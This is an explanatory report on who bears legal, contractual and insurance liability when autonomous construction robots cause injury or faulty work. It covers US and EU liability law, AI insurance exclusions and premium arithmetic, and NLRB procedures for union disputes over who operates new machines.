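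That September, the judge dismissed the claims against Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of the employer that had ordered the line. She let the product claims continue against Prodomax, the company that had designed, built and installed it. Prodomax argued that Holbrook had misused the line by climbing the wall. Under Michigan law, misuse was a defence only if it was not reasonably foreseeable, and Prodomax had put up the walls partly to stop people doing that. The judge, Jarbou (2021), did not decide in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* whether the line was defective.

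The reasoning matters for construction because people often take shortcuts on sites. A manufacturer that tells customers to fence off a robot has shown that it expects someone to walk in, so it will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen an electrician cutting through the robot's work area. It can still argue that the robot was as safe as a useful machine of its kind could be.

### Proving a defect in software that changes

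Holbrook's husband also claimed that the installer was negligent in programming the zones to shut down separately. The judge ruled that the program was a product, or at least part of the line's design, so the husband could bring only a product liability claim. Michigan caps damages in such claims unless the defendant was grossly negligent.

Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) suggests that the ruling may be an outlier, since courts have largely found that software is not a product. Whether software counts as a product makes little difference when a robot is sold with its software, because the family can claim that the whole excavator was defective. It matters more when a separate company supplies the navigation software or runs it from the cloud. If the software is not a product, the family must usually prove that that company was negligent.

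The family also has to find out which software version was running. Suppose the maker installed version 12 in March, the electrician died in May, and version 13 followed in June. An expert could run both versions on the excavator's sensor recording from May. If only version 13 stopped the bucket, that would suggest a safer design was possible, but the family would still have to show that the maker could reasonably have offered it by May. The test may be impossible without the recording, so the family's lawyer should immediately demand that it be preserved.

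Within hours of Holbrook's death, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening one door shut down all the zones involved. Federal courts do not let a claimant use such a change to prove that the earlier design was defective, although they may admit evidence of it if the maker disputes that the change was feasible. The rule keeps companies from delaying a safety update for fear that it might look like an admission.

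Makers also have duties after a sale. The State Bar of Michigan summarised a January 2026 case about an electric bicycle whose front forks buckled after earlier customers had reported damaged forks. The court held that Michigan's product law doesn't limit a seller's duty to use reasonable care after a product leaves its control. A robot company collects data from its whole fleet, so it may learn of a fault long before any customer does. If it knows that its excavators fail to detect crouching people and sends neither a warning nor an update, it is in a much worse legal position than a maker that receives no data from its machines.

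### Height-related injuries in New York

New York makes owners and contractors liable for many height-related injuries even if they were not careless. Under *N.Y. Labor Law Section 240*, often called the Scaffold Law, they must provide scaffolds, hoists, ladders and other devices that properly protect people doing building work. Owners of one- and two-family homes who don't direct the work are exempt. Owners and contractors still have this duty if they give the job to a subcontractor. The New York Real Estate Journal calls their liability "effectively absolute" once a worker proves that a violation caused the injury. A worker's carelessness doesn't reduce the award, but owners and contractors aren't liable if it was the only cause of the injury.

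The law gives New York owners a reason to want robots. If a ceiling-drilling robot that stands on the floor cuts a crew's time on lifts from 2,000 hours to 200, the crew spends 90 percent fewer hours at risk of a fall. The law protects only people, so it does not cover damage to a robot.

Some exposure remains. The law also covers workers hit by falling objects, according to the Business Council of New York State, which wants to change it, so a robot that lifts façade panels could lead to claims from workers below. Technicians may also have to go up to load or rescue the machine. If one of the engineers who recovered Raise Robotics' stalled arm near a slab edge had fallen doing the same job in New York, the owner and general contractor might have been liable even if neither was careless. By contrast, an excavator that hits someone at ground level would normally lead to an ordinary negligence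 claim.

Critics say the law raises costs and invites fraud, while supporters credit it with preventing many deaths (EC&M, *Debate Over New York's Scaffold Law*). Earlier attempts to repeal or change it failed. A January 2026 bill, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), would repeal its main provision. The law was still in force in November, when both sides were preparing for another fight (Brodsky, 2026, *Supporters, opponents of New York's Scaffold Law gear up for battle*). Repeal would remove one of the few legal rules that favour using robots.

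### Six hundred misplaced anchors

Suppose a robot sets 600 ceiling anchors in a hospital, each 50 millimetres from where it should be. Nobody is hurt, but replacing the anchors costs $48,000, at $80 each, and the pipe and duct crews lose ten working days. At $15,000 a day, the delay adds $150,000, for a total of $198,000.

The anchor subcontractor promised the general contractor that its work would match the plans. This promise is a warranty, and it applies even though a robot did the drilling. The subcontractor will have to replace the anchors and may also owe the cost of the delay.

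The subcontractor can then try to recover its losses from the robot company. If the subcontractor bought the robot, US sales law normally implies a promise that the machine is fit for its ordinary use, but sellers may disclaim that promise in writing. Many contracts also limit the buyer to a repair or refund and exclude losses from delay. If the robot company did the drilling for a fee, it sold a service and normally had to perform it in a workmanlike way. In *Farm Bureau Mut. Ins. Co. of MI v. Blarney Castle Oil Co* (State Bar of Michigan, 2025), which involved this duty, an appeals court allowed claims for negligence and breach of contract to proceed together.

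A precise promise in the contract is safer. Koenig (2015), in *Split $2M Verdict Over Robotic Car Part Assembly-Line Row*, reported on a trial over a robotic assembly line that couldn't reach its required speed. The jury could at least measure the line against that speed. A contractor could require 95 percent of anchors to be within 5 millimetres and state who pays for the rest.

Without a contract, recovery is much harder. Most states restrict negligence and product claims for purely financial loss, because they expect businesses to deal with such losses in their contracts. So the general contractor probably can't recover the $150,000 from the company that wrote the robot's navigation software. But if an anchor failed and the falling pipe wrecked a scanner, the scanner's owner could sue for the damage.

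### Errors in the digital building model

A robot may install everything exactly where the digital model shows it, but the model may be wrong. Since a 1918 Supreme Court decision, US contractors have generally been able to assume that the owner's plans are adequate. If they follow faulty plans correctly, the owner usually bears the cost and may be able to recover it from the designer.

This protection can disappear if the robot follows the wrong document. Construction contracts often give the signed drawings priority over the model. If the drawings show the anchors in the right place and the model doesn't, the subcontractor has departed from its contract even though the robot followed the model exactly.

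| Cause of the misplaced anchors | Firm that probably bears the loss first |
|---|---|
| The official design was wrong | Owner |
| The subcontractor loaded an old file or converted it badly | Anchor subcontractor |
| The general contractor supplied wrong reference points | General contractor |
| The robot misread correct reference points | Anchor subcontractor, with a claim against the robot company |

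Establishing the cause could be the hard part of assigning liability. CMAA's *Robots on Construction Sites Are Raising Legal Questions* (2023) describes a hypothetical robot that prints floor plans on a high-rise and makes errors on levels 9 to 15. The robot's operator blames the uploaded design file. The architect specified the robot but no procedure for checking its work, and the general contractor checked only level 8. The project's dispute board then needs a programming expert.

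A contractor can prevent much of this by keeping a copy of the exact file it loaded, recording the robot's position against fixed points and having someone measure a sample on every floor. An hour of checking on each floor costs far less than a $198,000 error.

Some states also allow a claim against whoever prepared the faulty information. In a dispute over building equipment, Michigan Courts (2024) describe negligent misrepresentation as a claim that needs no contract between the parties. The injured party must have justifiably relied on information prepared without reasonable care by someone who owed it a duty of care. A subcontractor misled by a designer's model might meet that test, but not if the designer had clearly marked the model as unsuitable for setting out work.

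### Indemnities and limits of liability

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or liability. A general contractor might require the earthwork firm to cover any claim arising from the excavator, and the earthwork firm might require the same from the robot company. If the electrician's employer also signed an indemnity, it could have to pay for the accident despite the workers' compensation bar.

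Courts often decide indemnity disputes on the exact wording of the contract. After a jury awarded more than $24 million over a defective braking system, Nissan sought the money from Continental, which had supplied parts of the system. The appeals court read the indemnity clause narrowly, as Taft's *Sixth Circuit Narrowly Interprets Indemnity Provision in Auto Part Supply Contract* explains. A robot maker that buys sensors and software from different suppliers should therefore ask who pays if each component works on its own but the combination fails.

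In the Holbrook case, Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax completed an assembly-line deal worth about $3.5 million without agreeing whose terms applied. Flex-N-Gate's standard terms required Prodomax to pay for Flex-N-Gate's legal defence, but the terms attached to Prodomax's quotation did not. Jarbou left it to a jury to decide whether the quotation was an offer, which could determine who paid the lawyers. Contractors often order equipment by exchanging forms in this way, but for an autonomous excavator they would do better to sign one negotiated agreement.

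Most states restrict indemnity clauses in construction contracts, typically by refusing to enforce those that make a subcontractor pay for someone else's negligence. On public projects in Michigan, a clause is void if it makes a contractor indemnify the public body for more than the contractor's own share of the fault, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Construction Law Update, May 2018* (2018). A general contractor therefore can't always pass the whole risk of a robot to a subcontractor. It is less clear whether each state's restrictions apply to robot rental agreements, which may not count as construction contracts.

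A limit of liability caps what one party can recover from another. If the robot company's contract caps its liability at three months' rent, say $30,000, the anchor subcontractor could be left with $168,000 of the loss even if the robot alone caused it. The cap wouldn't bind the electrician's family, who never agreed to it.

An indemnity protects a contractor only if the company that gave it can pay. CMAA warns that robot providers may be unable to pay for serious injuries. A startup with ten employees could not pay a $72 million verdict, and a general contractor may reasonably refuse its robot unless an insurer or a larger company backs the indemnity.

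### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union is making it easier to bring injury claims against robot makers. Its new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products first sold or used after 8 December 2026.

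Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer that still controls the software is liable for defects caused by an update and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a robot outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into use is liable as a manufacturer, as is a contractor that builds robots for its own sites. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer.

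The changes to the rules of proof may matter even more. Once the electrician's family showed that their claim was plausible, a court could order the robot company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs. If the company didn't comply, the court would presume that the excavator was defective. It would presume the same if the excavator didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the family might need to show only that a defect was likely. The company could rebut each presumption, and it would not be liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

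The directive doesn't cover the misplaced anchors, because only individuals can claim and it excludes damage to property used solely for professional purposes. It counts a "digital manufacturing file" as a product, but defines this as a template for making a movable object. A file that guides a robot cutting wall panels in a factory would probably qualify, but a plan for marking wall positions on a concrete floor probably would not.

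In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove negligence claims, including those against companies that use AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The family can therefore prove a claim against the excavator's maker more easily, but must rely on national law to claim that the earthwork firm used the machine carelessly.

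### The AI LEAD Act

The closest US proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law, replacing what Lanphear (2025) describes as the majority rule that electronic data is not a product. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include the software in an autonomous excavator.

The bill would make the developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. A court could infer a defect without proof of the specific fault if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. The bill would make a firm that only uses the system liable if the firm substantially modified or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The earthwork firm could still face an ordinary negligence claim, because the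 bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

The bill could also affect the anchor dispute. It covers financial injury and would prohibit developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with users, so the anchor subcontractor might be able to challenge the $30,000 cap. However, it is unclear whether a business could sue under the bill, which refers throughout to harm to businesses but lists only individuals and government attorneys as those who may sue.

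| | Usual US state law | New EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sold separately | Often not a product | A product | A product |
| Proof of a defect | Mostly up to the injured person | Court may presume it | Court may infer it |
| Purely financial loss | Mostly a matter of contract | Not covered | Covered, but companies may be unable to sue |
| Cap in a contract between two firms | Usually enforceable | Left to national law | Unenforceable if unreasonable |

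In August 2026, almost a year after sponsors introduced the bill, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as "introduced". If the bill passed in its current form, robot companies would probably raise their prices to cover losses that their contracts now leave with contractors. A small subcontractor could still be better off paying a higher rental price than risking an uncapped loss from one bad file.

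## What insurers cover, exclude and charge for

One large claim can cost a subcontractor more than it earns in a year, so before it starts work, the other firms on a project want proof that an insurer will pay such a claim.

### Proof of cover before work begins

The bank that finances a building normally requires insurance as a condition of the loan. The owner writes minimum coverage amounts into its contract with the general contractor, which passes similar terms down to each subcontractor. The subcontractor's broker then issues a certificate of insurance, which lists the subcontractor's policies and their limits. GEICO's *Insurance 101 For Construction Contractors* includes a site's demand for certificates among the factors that determine which policies a contractor needs. A firm without a certificate usually can't start work, even if its robot breaks no law.

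These demands come mostly from contracts. Thirty-eight US states have liability insurance rules for autonomous road vehicles, with minimums from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). There is generally no such minimum for an autonomous excavator that stays on a private site, so the owner and lender decide how much cover to require.

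An insurance certificate seldom lists every exclusion. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's alert, warns that many owners and public agencies still assume a standard general liability policy gives broad protection. A new exclusion can put a contractor in breach of its contract without anyone noticing until a claim arrives. A robot could work for months under a policy that wouldn't pay for a claim involving it, even though the certificate looked right.

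### Which policy pays for which loss

| Policy | What it normally pays for | Losses it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | Injuries to the policyholder's own employees | Injuries to anyone else |
| General liability | Injuries to other people and damage to their property | The policyholder's own faulty work, professional services, sometimes AI |
| Builder's risk | Accidental damage to the unfinished building | The cost of redoing bad work |
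| Equipment | Theft of the robot or damage to it | Wear, breakdown, lost working time |
| Professional liability | Losses from errors in design and similar services | Mistakes in ordinary building work |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' losses when a technology product fails | Injuries and physical damage, in many policies |
| Cyber | The cost of a hack or data breach | Most physical injuries |

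None of these policies was written for construction AI, as the trade magazine AWCI Construction Dimensions (2026) points out. That alone doesn't create a gap, because a general liability policy covers accidental injury and damage unless an exclusion removes them. The standard policy does exclude aircraft, including drones, and insurers now sell drone cover as an addition to it or separately. Taft's *Insuring Your Construction Project's Eye In The Sky* discusses the cover that contractors need whether they fly a drone themselves or hire someone to do it.

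Suppose the driverless excavator killed the electrician because its software misclassified her as a pile of gravel. If her family claims workers' compensation and also sues the earthwork firm, the firm's general liability policy should pay for its defence and for damages up to the policy limit. A standard policy without an AI or cyber exclusion applies to a software fault as it would to a driver's mistake.

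The company that wrote the software is more likely to have a gap in its cover, and could have to pay the family itself even if it has general liability, technology errors and omissions, and cyber insurance. Its general liability policy may exclude technology services. IMA's *Emerging Liability Exposures in Advanced Manufacturing* recommends technology errors and omissions insurance for failures that general liability and cyber policies don't cover, but many such policies exclude injuries. Cyber insurance would probably pay little. The broker WTW, quoted in Hinton (2026), *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*, says its injury cover is usually limited to mental anguish and emotional distress.

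The insurers may also disagree about what happened. Yoav Levy, who runs the monitoring company Upstream, told Hinton that a hack, a software fault and a wrong setting can cause the same damage but fall under different policies. Levy sells the monitoring that would settle the matter, but he is right about the problem. Since 2020 the Lloyd's insurance market in London has required property policies to state whether they cover losses from cyber incidents, but the contractor must still show whether there was one.

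The 600 misplaced hospital anchors would probably be an uninsured loss for the subcontractor. General liability policies normally exclude the cost of redoing the policyholder's own work, in this case $48,000 for new anchors. They usually also exclude the $150,000 delay if the anchors damaged nothing else. A human crew that misread the drawing would face the same exclusions, although it might have noticed the error before installing all 600.

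If a robot's software moves an anchor to avoid a steel bar in the concrete, an insurer may treat that decision as design, which is a professional service, rather than construction. Contractors' general liability policies frequently exclude professional services, according to Construction Owners' *Contractors Face Hidden Insurance Gaps Beyond General Liability* (2025). A contractor can buy professional liability cover to fill this gap.

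### Do the new AI exclusions reach robots?

The Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the ISO that publishes robot standards) is part of the data company Verisk and writes standard forms for US insurers. In 2025 it filed new optional exclusions for generative AI, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, describes three exclusion forms. CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as libel from a contractor's general liability policy. CG 40 48 removes only the libel-type cover, so it hardly affects robots. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work, so it is important for robot makers.

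The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses" (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025). They list text, images, audio, video and code as examples of such output. A laser scanner with fixed rules falls outside the definition because it doesn't learn from data. A neural network that detects people might be covered, since it does learn from data and an insurer could argue that its signal to brake is a "response".

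Reading the exclusion to cover every trained network seems too broad. The word "generative" would then add little to the exclusion, and US courts generally interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer. Big I also distinguishes generative AI from AI that processes data and makes decisions, which fairly describes a person detector. A humanoid controlled by a model built from a language model is a harder case, particularly if the model writes out a plan before the robot moves.

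The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, and many courts interpret that phrase to require only a loose causal link. In Gallagher's example, an error in an AI-assisted shop drawing contributes to a structural failure, and the insurer might refuse to pay even though the contractor's staff approved the drawing. By the same reasoning, an insurer could dispute a claim over an excavator with no generative AI on board if a chatbot had drafted its digging plan or if a coding assistant, perhaps without the contractor's knowledge, had written part of its braking software.

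Lawyers disagree about how broadly AI exclusions will apply. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, by the construction law firm Cohen Seglias, says the wording may bar claims involving any aspect of AI. Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who represent insurance buyers, argues that even broad exclusions may not apply, depending on the facts of a claim. Until there is a ruling on a robot accident, a contractor would be unwise to assume that courts will read the exclusions narrowly.

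Some insurers use less ambiguous wording. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, which Big I quotes, applies to any "use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Berkley wrote it mainly for professional and management liability policies, but in a contractor's general liability policy it would exclude the use of an autonomous excavator.

It is unclear how many contractors' policies now exclude AI-related damages. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude these damages from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Cohen Seglias notes that the Insurance Services Office's forms are the basis for about 82 percent of US property and casualty policies, but the AI exclusions are optional, so the share of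 policies with them could be far lower. A founder of Testudo, a startup that sells replacement cover, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately.

Contractors can often negotiate the exclusion. Jones Day (2026) suggests asking the insurer to delete it or to restore cover for bodily injury and property damage. Restoring that cover would solve most of the problem for a robot user, since those are the main losses that general liability insurance pays for. Chubb was among the companies that sought exclusions, but its *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* recommends treating AI as something that multiplies existing risks. Insurers that follow this recommendation have reason to agree to the contractor's request.

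### What a robot does to the premium

Workers' compensation insurers in the United States charge a rate for every $100 of payroll. The rate depends on the trade, so a roofer costs more to insure than an office worker. Insurers then multiply the premium by an experience factor, which compares the firm's past claims with those of similar firms. A firm with a better record than average might have a factor of 0.9, which lowers its premium by 10 percent.

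Take a contractor with a payroll of $10 million, a rate of $8 and a factor of 0.9:

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{100} \times 8 \times 0.9 = 720{,}000$$

Its premium is $720,000 a year. If robots let it cut payroll by 30 percent and its rate and factor stay the same, the premium falls by $216,000 to $504,000.

The contractor then has to insure the robots. Suppose it runs ten machines worth $300,000 each, equipment cover costs 2 percent of their value, and the liability insurer adds $50,000. The extra cover costs $110,000, which leaves a net saving of $106,000. The robots would raise the total insurance bill only if their cover cost more than $21,600 each. Even then, the contractor would compare the increase with the $3 million it no longer pays in wages and with the price of the machines.

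The saving shrinks if the contractor has to hire technicians. Another $500,000 of payroll at the same rate would add $36,000 to the premium. If the robots prevent injuries, the experience factor should improve, but with a delay, because it usually reflects three earlier years of claims. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 would save this contractor another $56,000 a year.

Insurers also base many contractors' general liability premiums on payroll. Replacing half a crew with a robot would reduce that premium too, even if the robot is as likely as the workers it replaced to hit a passing electrician. Insurers will probably correct this by charging for robots separately or by basing the premium on revenue.

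### Pricing a machine with no claims history

An insurer sets a price by estimating how often accidents happen and how much they cost. It has decades of claims data on human-driven excavators but very little on driverless ones.

Suppose 100 robots work for a year without seriously injuring anyone. At 95 percent confidence, their true rate could still be as high as three serious injuries a year. If each claim costs $2 million, the insurer might need up to $60,000 per robot a year just to pay claims. After 3,000 robot-years without a serious injury, that figure falls to $2,000, even if the robots are no safer than before. An insurer wouldn't necessarily charge the upper figure, but it would add something for the uncertainty.

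Pilots give insurers some of the experience they lack. Tokio Marine & Nichido, Japan's largest property insurer, described its work on delivery robot trials in *自動配送ロボットの安心・安全な普及に向けて* (2023). The company handled more than two million accidents a year, but it was still assessing the risks of these robots and discussing cover with customers individually.

Site telemetry, the data that machines send back as they work, can speed this up by recording emergency stops and near misses, but the insurer must check that these events predict claims. Two insurers, MSI and Nationwide, have invested in Upstream, but the company didn't tell Hinton whether either uses its data to decide whom to insure or at what price. Car insurance is further ahead. Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50 percent less per mile when the car's self-driving software is on, according to PYMNTS. Tesla has a large fleet of similar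 cars, while a construction robot company may have a few dozen machines doing different jobs.

A manufacturer can also take on some of the risk. If it guarantees to pay the first $1 million of any claim that its software causes, the contractor's insurer takes on less risk. Like an indemnity, the guarantee is only useful if the manufacturer can pay, so AWCI Construction Dimensions advises contractors to require meaningful amounts of technology errors and omissions insurance from their vendors. If a robot could injure someone, the contractor should check that the vendor's insurance covers injuries too.

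### Policies written for robots

Insurers in Asia have begun to sell cover specifically for autonomous machines. Tokio Marine & Nichido planned to launch a policy for AI robots in November 2026, and Ziegler (2026), in *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein*, reported late that month that it was on offer. According to PYMNTS, the policy pays for repairs, for injury and property damage claims, and for either replacement workers' wages or the rental of a substitute robot. The replacement cover would help a contractor that no longer has a crew to call back when the robot breaks down.

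Premiums are about 20 percent higher than for conventional industrial cover. If the same percentage applied to the $110,000 in the example above, it would add $22,000. A busy construction site could well cost more to insure than a factory, but the surcharge would have to be about ten times that amount to cancel the saving on workers' compensation.

In China, the insurer CPIC sells insurance for humanoid robots by the day, week or month, which would suit a contractor renting a robot for one job. Chinese buyers had worried about breaking robots and being unable to afford compensation, according to China Youth Daily's *智能机器人“上岗” 风险该由谁来担* (2026). Britain also has a new humanoid policy, but *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* (O’Hanlon, 2026) describes it as household insurance.

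Insurers can fill a gap in cover quickly when they know the machine. Motor insurance covered Japanese trials of delivery robots until April 2023, when a change in traffic law put the robots under rules similar to those for pedestrians. The following month, the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa and the robot maker ZMP announced a dedicated policy (Aioi Nissay Dowa, *「自動運転ロボット専用保険プラン」の販売を開始*, 2023).

US contractors may not need a new kind of policy for most robots. NIP Group's programme for site preparation and paving firms consists of general liability, vehicle, workers' compensation, equipment and completed-work insurance, all of which contractors already buy, although NIP Group markets it by saying that standard construction cover was not written with automated graders in mind. The wording of a policy's exclusions probably matters more than whether it is sold as robot insurance.

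### Small contractors and companies that can insure themselves

A small drywall contractor usually buys a standard policy once a year and has little say in its wording. If its insurer adds CG 40 47 at renewal, the contractor can try another insurer or buy separate AI cover. According to Big I, Testudo's planned policy covers injuries from "reliance on, or interaction with, AI-generated outputs". That might cover an injury caused by an AI-written safety plan, but it is less clear whether it would cover a passer-by hit by a robot.

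A technology company building a $10 billion data centre campus has far more choice. It can self-insure, for example by paying the first $10 million of each claim and buying insurance only for larger losses. A $72 million verdict would be less than 1 percent of the project's cost, but more than seven times the annual payroll of the contractor in the premium example. If the company builds with its own cash, no lender can require a particular policy. In most states, it would still need the state's approval to self-insure workers' compensation.

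The company can also buy a wrap-up, a single insurance programme that covers the owner, the general contractor and most subcontractors on one project. Chubb's *Construction Insurance* offers project-specific wrap-ups and workers' compensation whose final cost depends partly on the buyer's own losses. With a wrap-up, the owner can negotiate the policy wording on robots once for everyone. If an excavator injures an electrician, one liability insurer can defend both the earthwork firm and the general contractor, which avoids a dispute between two insurers. Wrap-ups usually exclude the contractors' equipment and often the suppliers, so the robot and its maker still need separate cover.

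For a project of that size, insurance adds cost and some negotiation. A small contractor may be unable to use its robot on a site if the owner demands cover for AI-related injuries and the contractor's insurer refuses to provide it. The contractor may then have to wait until its next renewal or until another insurer gains experience with the machine. Negotiations don't always delay the work, though. Tilbury Douglas put its humanoid robot to work before it had settled liability with its insurers.

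A bad accident could make cover much scarcer. If a driverless excavator killed several people, insurers might exclude all such machines at their next renewals, even those with good safety records. The technology company could keep operating its machines at its own risk, but most small contractors would have to stop using theirs.

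## Which union's members operate the robot

A contractor with an insured robot still has to choose who operates it. On a union site, each union claims a range of work, called its craft jurisdiction, for the workers it represents. If two unions both claim the work of operating the robot, they have a jurisdictional dispute, and one of them may picket until the whole site stops, even if neither objects to the robot. The United States has two main procedures for settling such disputes, one run by a federal agency and one by the building trades. Both decide whose members get the work, but neither can ban the robot. A union may still try to restrict it through a work preservation clause or a project labor agreement.

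### Why a new machine starts disputes

Building unions define some work by the task and some by the machine. Carpenters claim framing and drywall, laborers claim much of the demolition and carrying, and operating engineers claim cranes, excavators and other heavy equipment. In some areas, the operating engineers' union also represents surveyors.

A single robot can do work that belongs to several trades. Fortune (2024) describes a machine from Rugged Robotics that draws lines, columns and the diameters of water pipes on the floor. Architects, plumbers, structural engineers and electricians traditionally marked these out with tape measures and chalk lines. On a union site, carpenters could claim the wall lines, plumbers the pipe marks, surveyors the measuring, and operating engineers the machine.

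Ordinary machines have caused similar disputes for decades. In *International Union of Operating Engineers, Local 18* (1970), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector labor law, ruled on a modified forklift. It lifted precast panels, carried them and held them in place, which made it partly a crane, and a laborer had been the first to run it. A 1981 NLRB case involved a backhoe that one firm used for digging, clean-up, moving materials and helping masons. The laborer who drove it spent only about half his time at the controls, so he was neither a full-time operator nor an ordinary laborer.

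A printing dispute from 1998 may be closer to the robot's case. An employer's agreement with two unions gave one of them all the work before printing and the other all presses and platemaking. That division was clear until the employer bought an electronic duplicating machine that combined two stages of printing, and each union claimed it. The Board awarded it to the union the employer had chosen, according to Susanin, Widman & Brennan's *The New Era of Jurisdictional Disputes*, a paper by a law firm that takes the employers' side.

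### How a strike threat brings in the Board

Section 8(b)(4)(D) of the National Labor Relations Act bars a union from striking or picketing, or threatening to do so, to make an employer give work to its members instead of another group. If an employer files a charge under that section, section 10(k) directs the National Labor Relations Board to settle the underlying dispute first.

According to the NLRB's *Jurisdictional disputes (Section 8(b)(4)(D) & 10(k))*, the parties have ten days after notice of the charge to show that they have settled the dispute or agreed on a way to settle it. If they haven't and the charge has merit, the regional office holds a hearing and sends the record to the Board. The Board needs reasonable cause to believe that two groups claim the work and that a union used forbidden pressure, so a letter claiming the robot without such pressure isn't enough.

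The Board then typically weighs six factors:

- what the employer's union contracts say about the work
- who does the work now
- the employer's preference and past practice
- practice in the area and the industry
- the skills and training of each group
- economy and efficiency

It can consider anything else relevant and has no fixed weights.

Until 1961, the Board often avoided choosing between competing unions. At the broadcaster CBS, a technicians' union and a stage employees' union had argued for years over the lighting of programs away from the home studio. Both had contracts with CBS, but neither contract clearly covered the work. When CBS gave the stage employees the lighting for a major telecast from the Waldorf-Astoria Hotel in New York, the technicians refused to run the cameras, and CBS had to cancel the program. The Board ruled that the technicians had no right to the work, but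 it would not award it to anyone.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Congress had told the Board to "determine the dispute", so the Board had to consider custom, practice and other relevant matters and then award the work to one group. The Court observed that employers in such cases often don't care which union wins as long as the other union leaves them alone. It also noted that the procedure covers disputes between a union and unorganised workers. A robot company's non-union technicians could therefore be one of the rival groups.

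The employer usually gets the result it wants. Susanin, Widman & Brennan quote a practitioners' handbook from 2000 that found the Board sides with the employer's preferred group "in the vast majority of cases". The handbook's exception is an employer that abandons its original assignment when that assignment also contradicted its past practice. Neither publication gives a count, and Susanin, Widman & Brennan write for employers, but most of the Board decisions described here fit the pattern.

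The union that already has the work benefits from a Board case, so it may threaten to strike if the employer reassigns the work, which gives the employer grounds to file a charge. In a 2005 case, the Teamsters and the Operating Engineers disputed whose members should operate truck-mounted cranes that both delivered building parts and hoisted them into place. The company's president testified that the Teamsters wanted the Board to hear the dispute and that he wasn't sure they would have picketed. The Operating Engineers called the threat a sham, but the Board went ahead with the case because nobody had admitted to collusion.

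A union can sometimes keep the Board from deciding who gets the work by avoiding threats. Many general contractors promise a union that they will hire only subcontractors who have a contract with it. Since 1995, the Board has held that a union is not claiming the subcontractor's work when it peacefully files a grievance against the general contractor for breaking that promise. The Board then has no jurisdictional dispute to decide, and the subcontractor's preference for its own robot crew may not protect it from losing the job.

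### Two days lost at the Field Museum

In January 2004, the general contractor for an annex to the Field Museum in Chicago hired Nickelson Industrial Service to remove temporary beams and pipe. Nickelson's workers had to cut up the beams and pipe and carry the pieces by forklift to a spot where a crane could lift them out. The firm had a contract with Local 4 of the Laborers' union and had always used its members to drive forklifts.

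According to the NLRB's *Operating Engineers Local 150 (Nickelson Industrial)* (2004), a crane lowered the forklifts into the building on February 2, and laborers started driving them. Agents of Operating Engineers Local 150 came to the site the same day and claimed the work. To prevent a stoppage, Nickelson arranged for a crane company to supply three of Local 150's members, who took over the next day.

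On February 10, Local 4 demanded the work back, and four laborers replaced the operating engineers. Nickelson's president, Jeffrey Lev, told the unions to settle the matter themselves and said he would accept their answer. He testified that a Local 150 agent replied that "he was going to pull his people off", which the agent denied. Nickelson filed its charge that day. On February 11, Local 150 began picketing and shut down work for two days. On February 12, the general contractor took the forklift work back from Nickelson, and Local 150's members did it from then on.

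The Board held a hearing on March 1 and issued its decision on August 31, more than six months after the charge.

| Factor | What the Board found | Group it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Nickelson's contract with the Laborers covered "interior wrecking"; it had none with the Operating Engineers | Laborers |
| Employer's preference and past practice | Nickelson wanted laborers and had always used them | Laborers |
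| Area and industry practice | All the employers in Chicago's demolition association used laborers for this work | Laborers |
| Skills and experience | Both unions trained their forklift drivers and required certificates | Neither |
| Economy and efficiency | Laborers could also cut the beams and pipe; operating engineers only drove | Laborers |
| A 1991 agreement between the unions | It covered certain forklifts and small loaders used by masonry and concrete contractors | Neither |

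The Board awarded the forklift work to the laborers. Members of Local 150, which lost the case, had driven the forklifts while the Board was deciding. The general contractor had said it would return the work to Nickelson if the laborers won, but many demolition jobs don't last six months.

The site lost only two days during the six-month case because somebody carried on with the work, so a long case doesn't have to delay the building for long. The regional office can also ask a federal court to halt picketing while a case is pending, and an employer can sue the union for losses from an unlawful jurisdictional strike.

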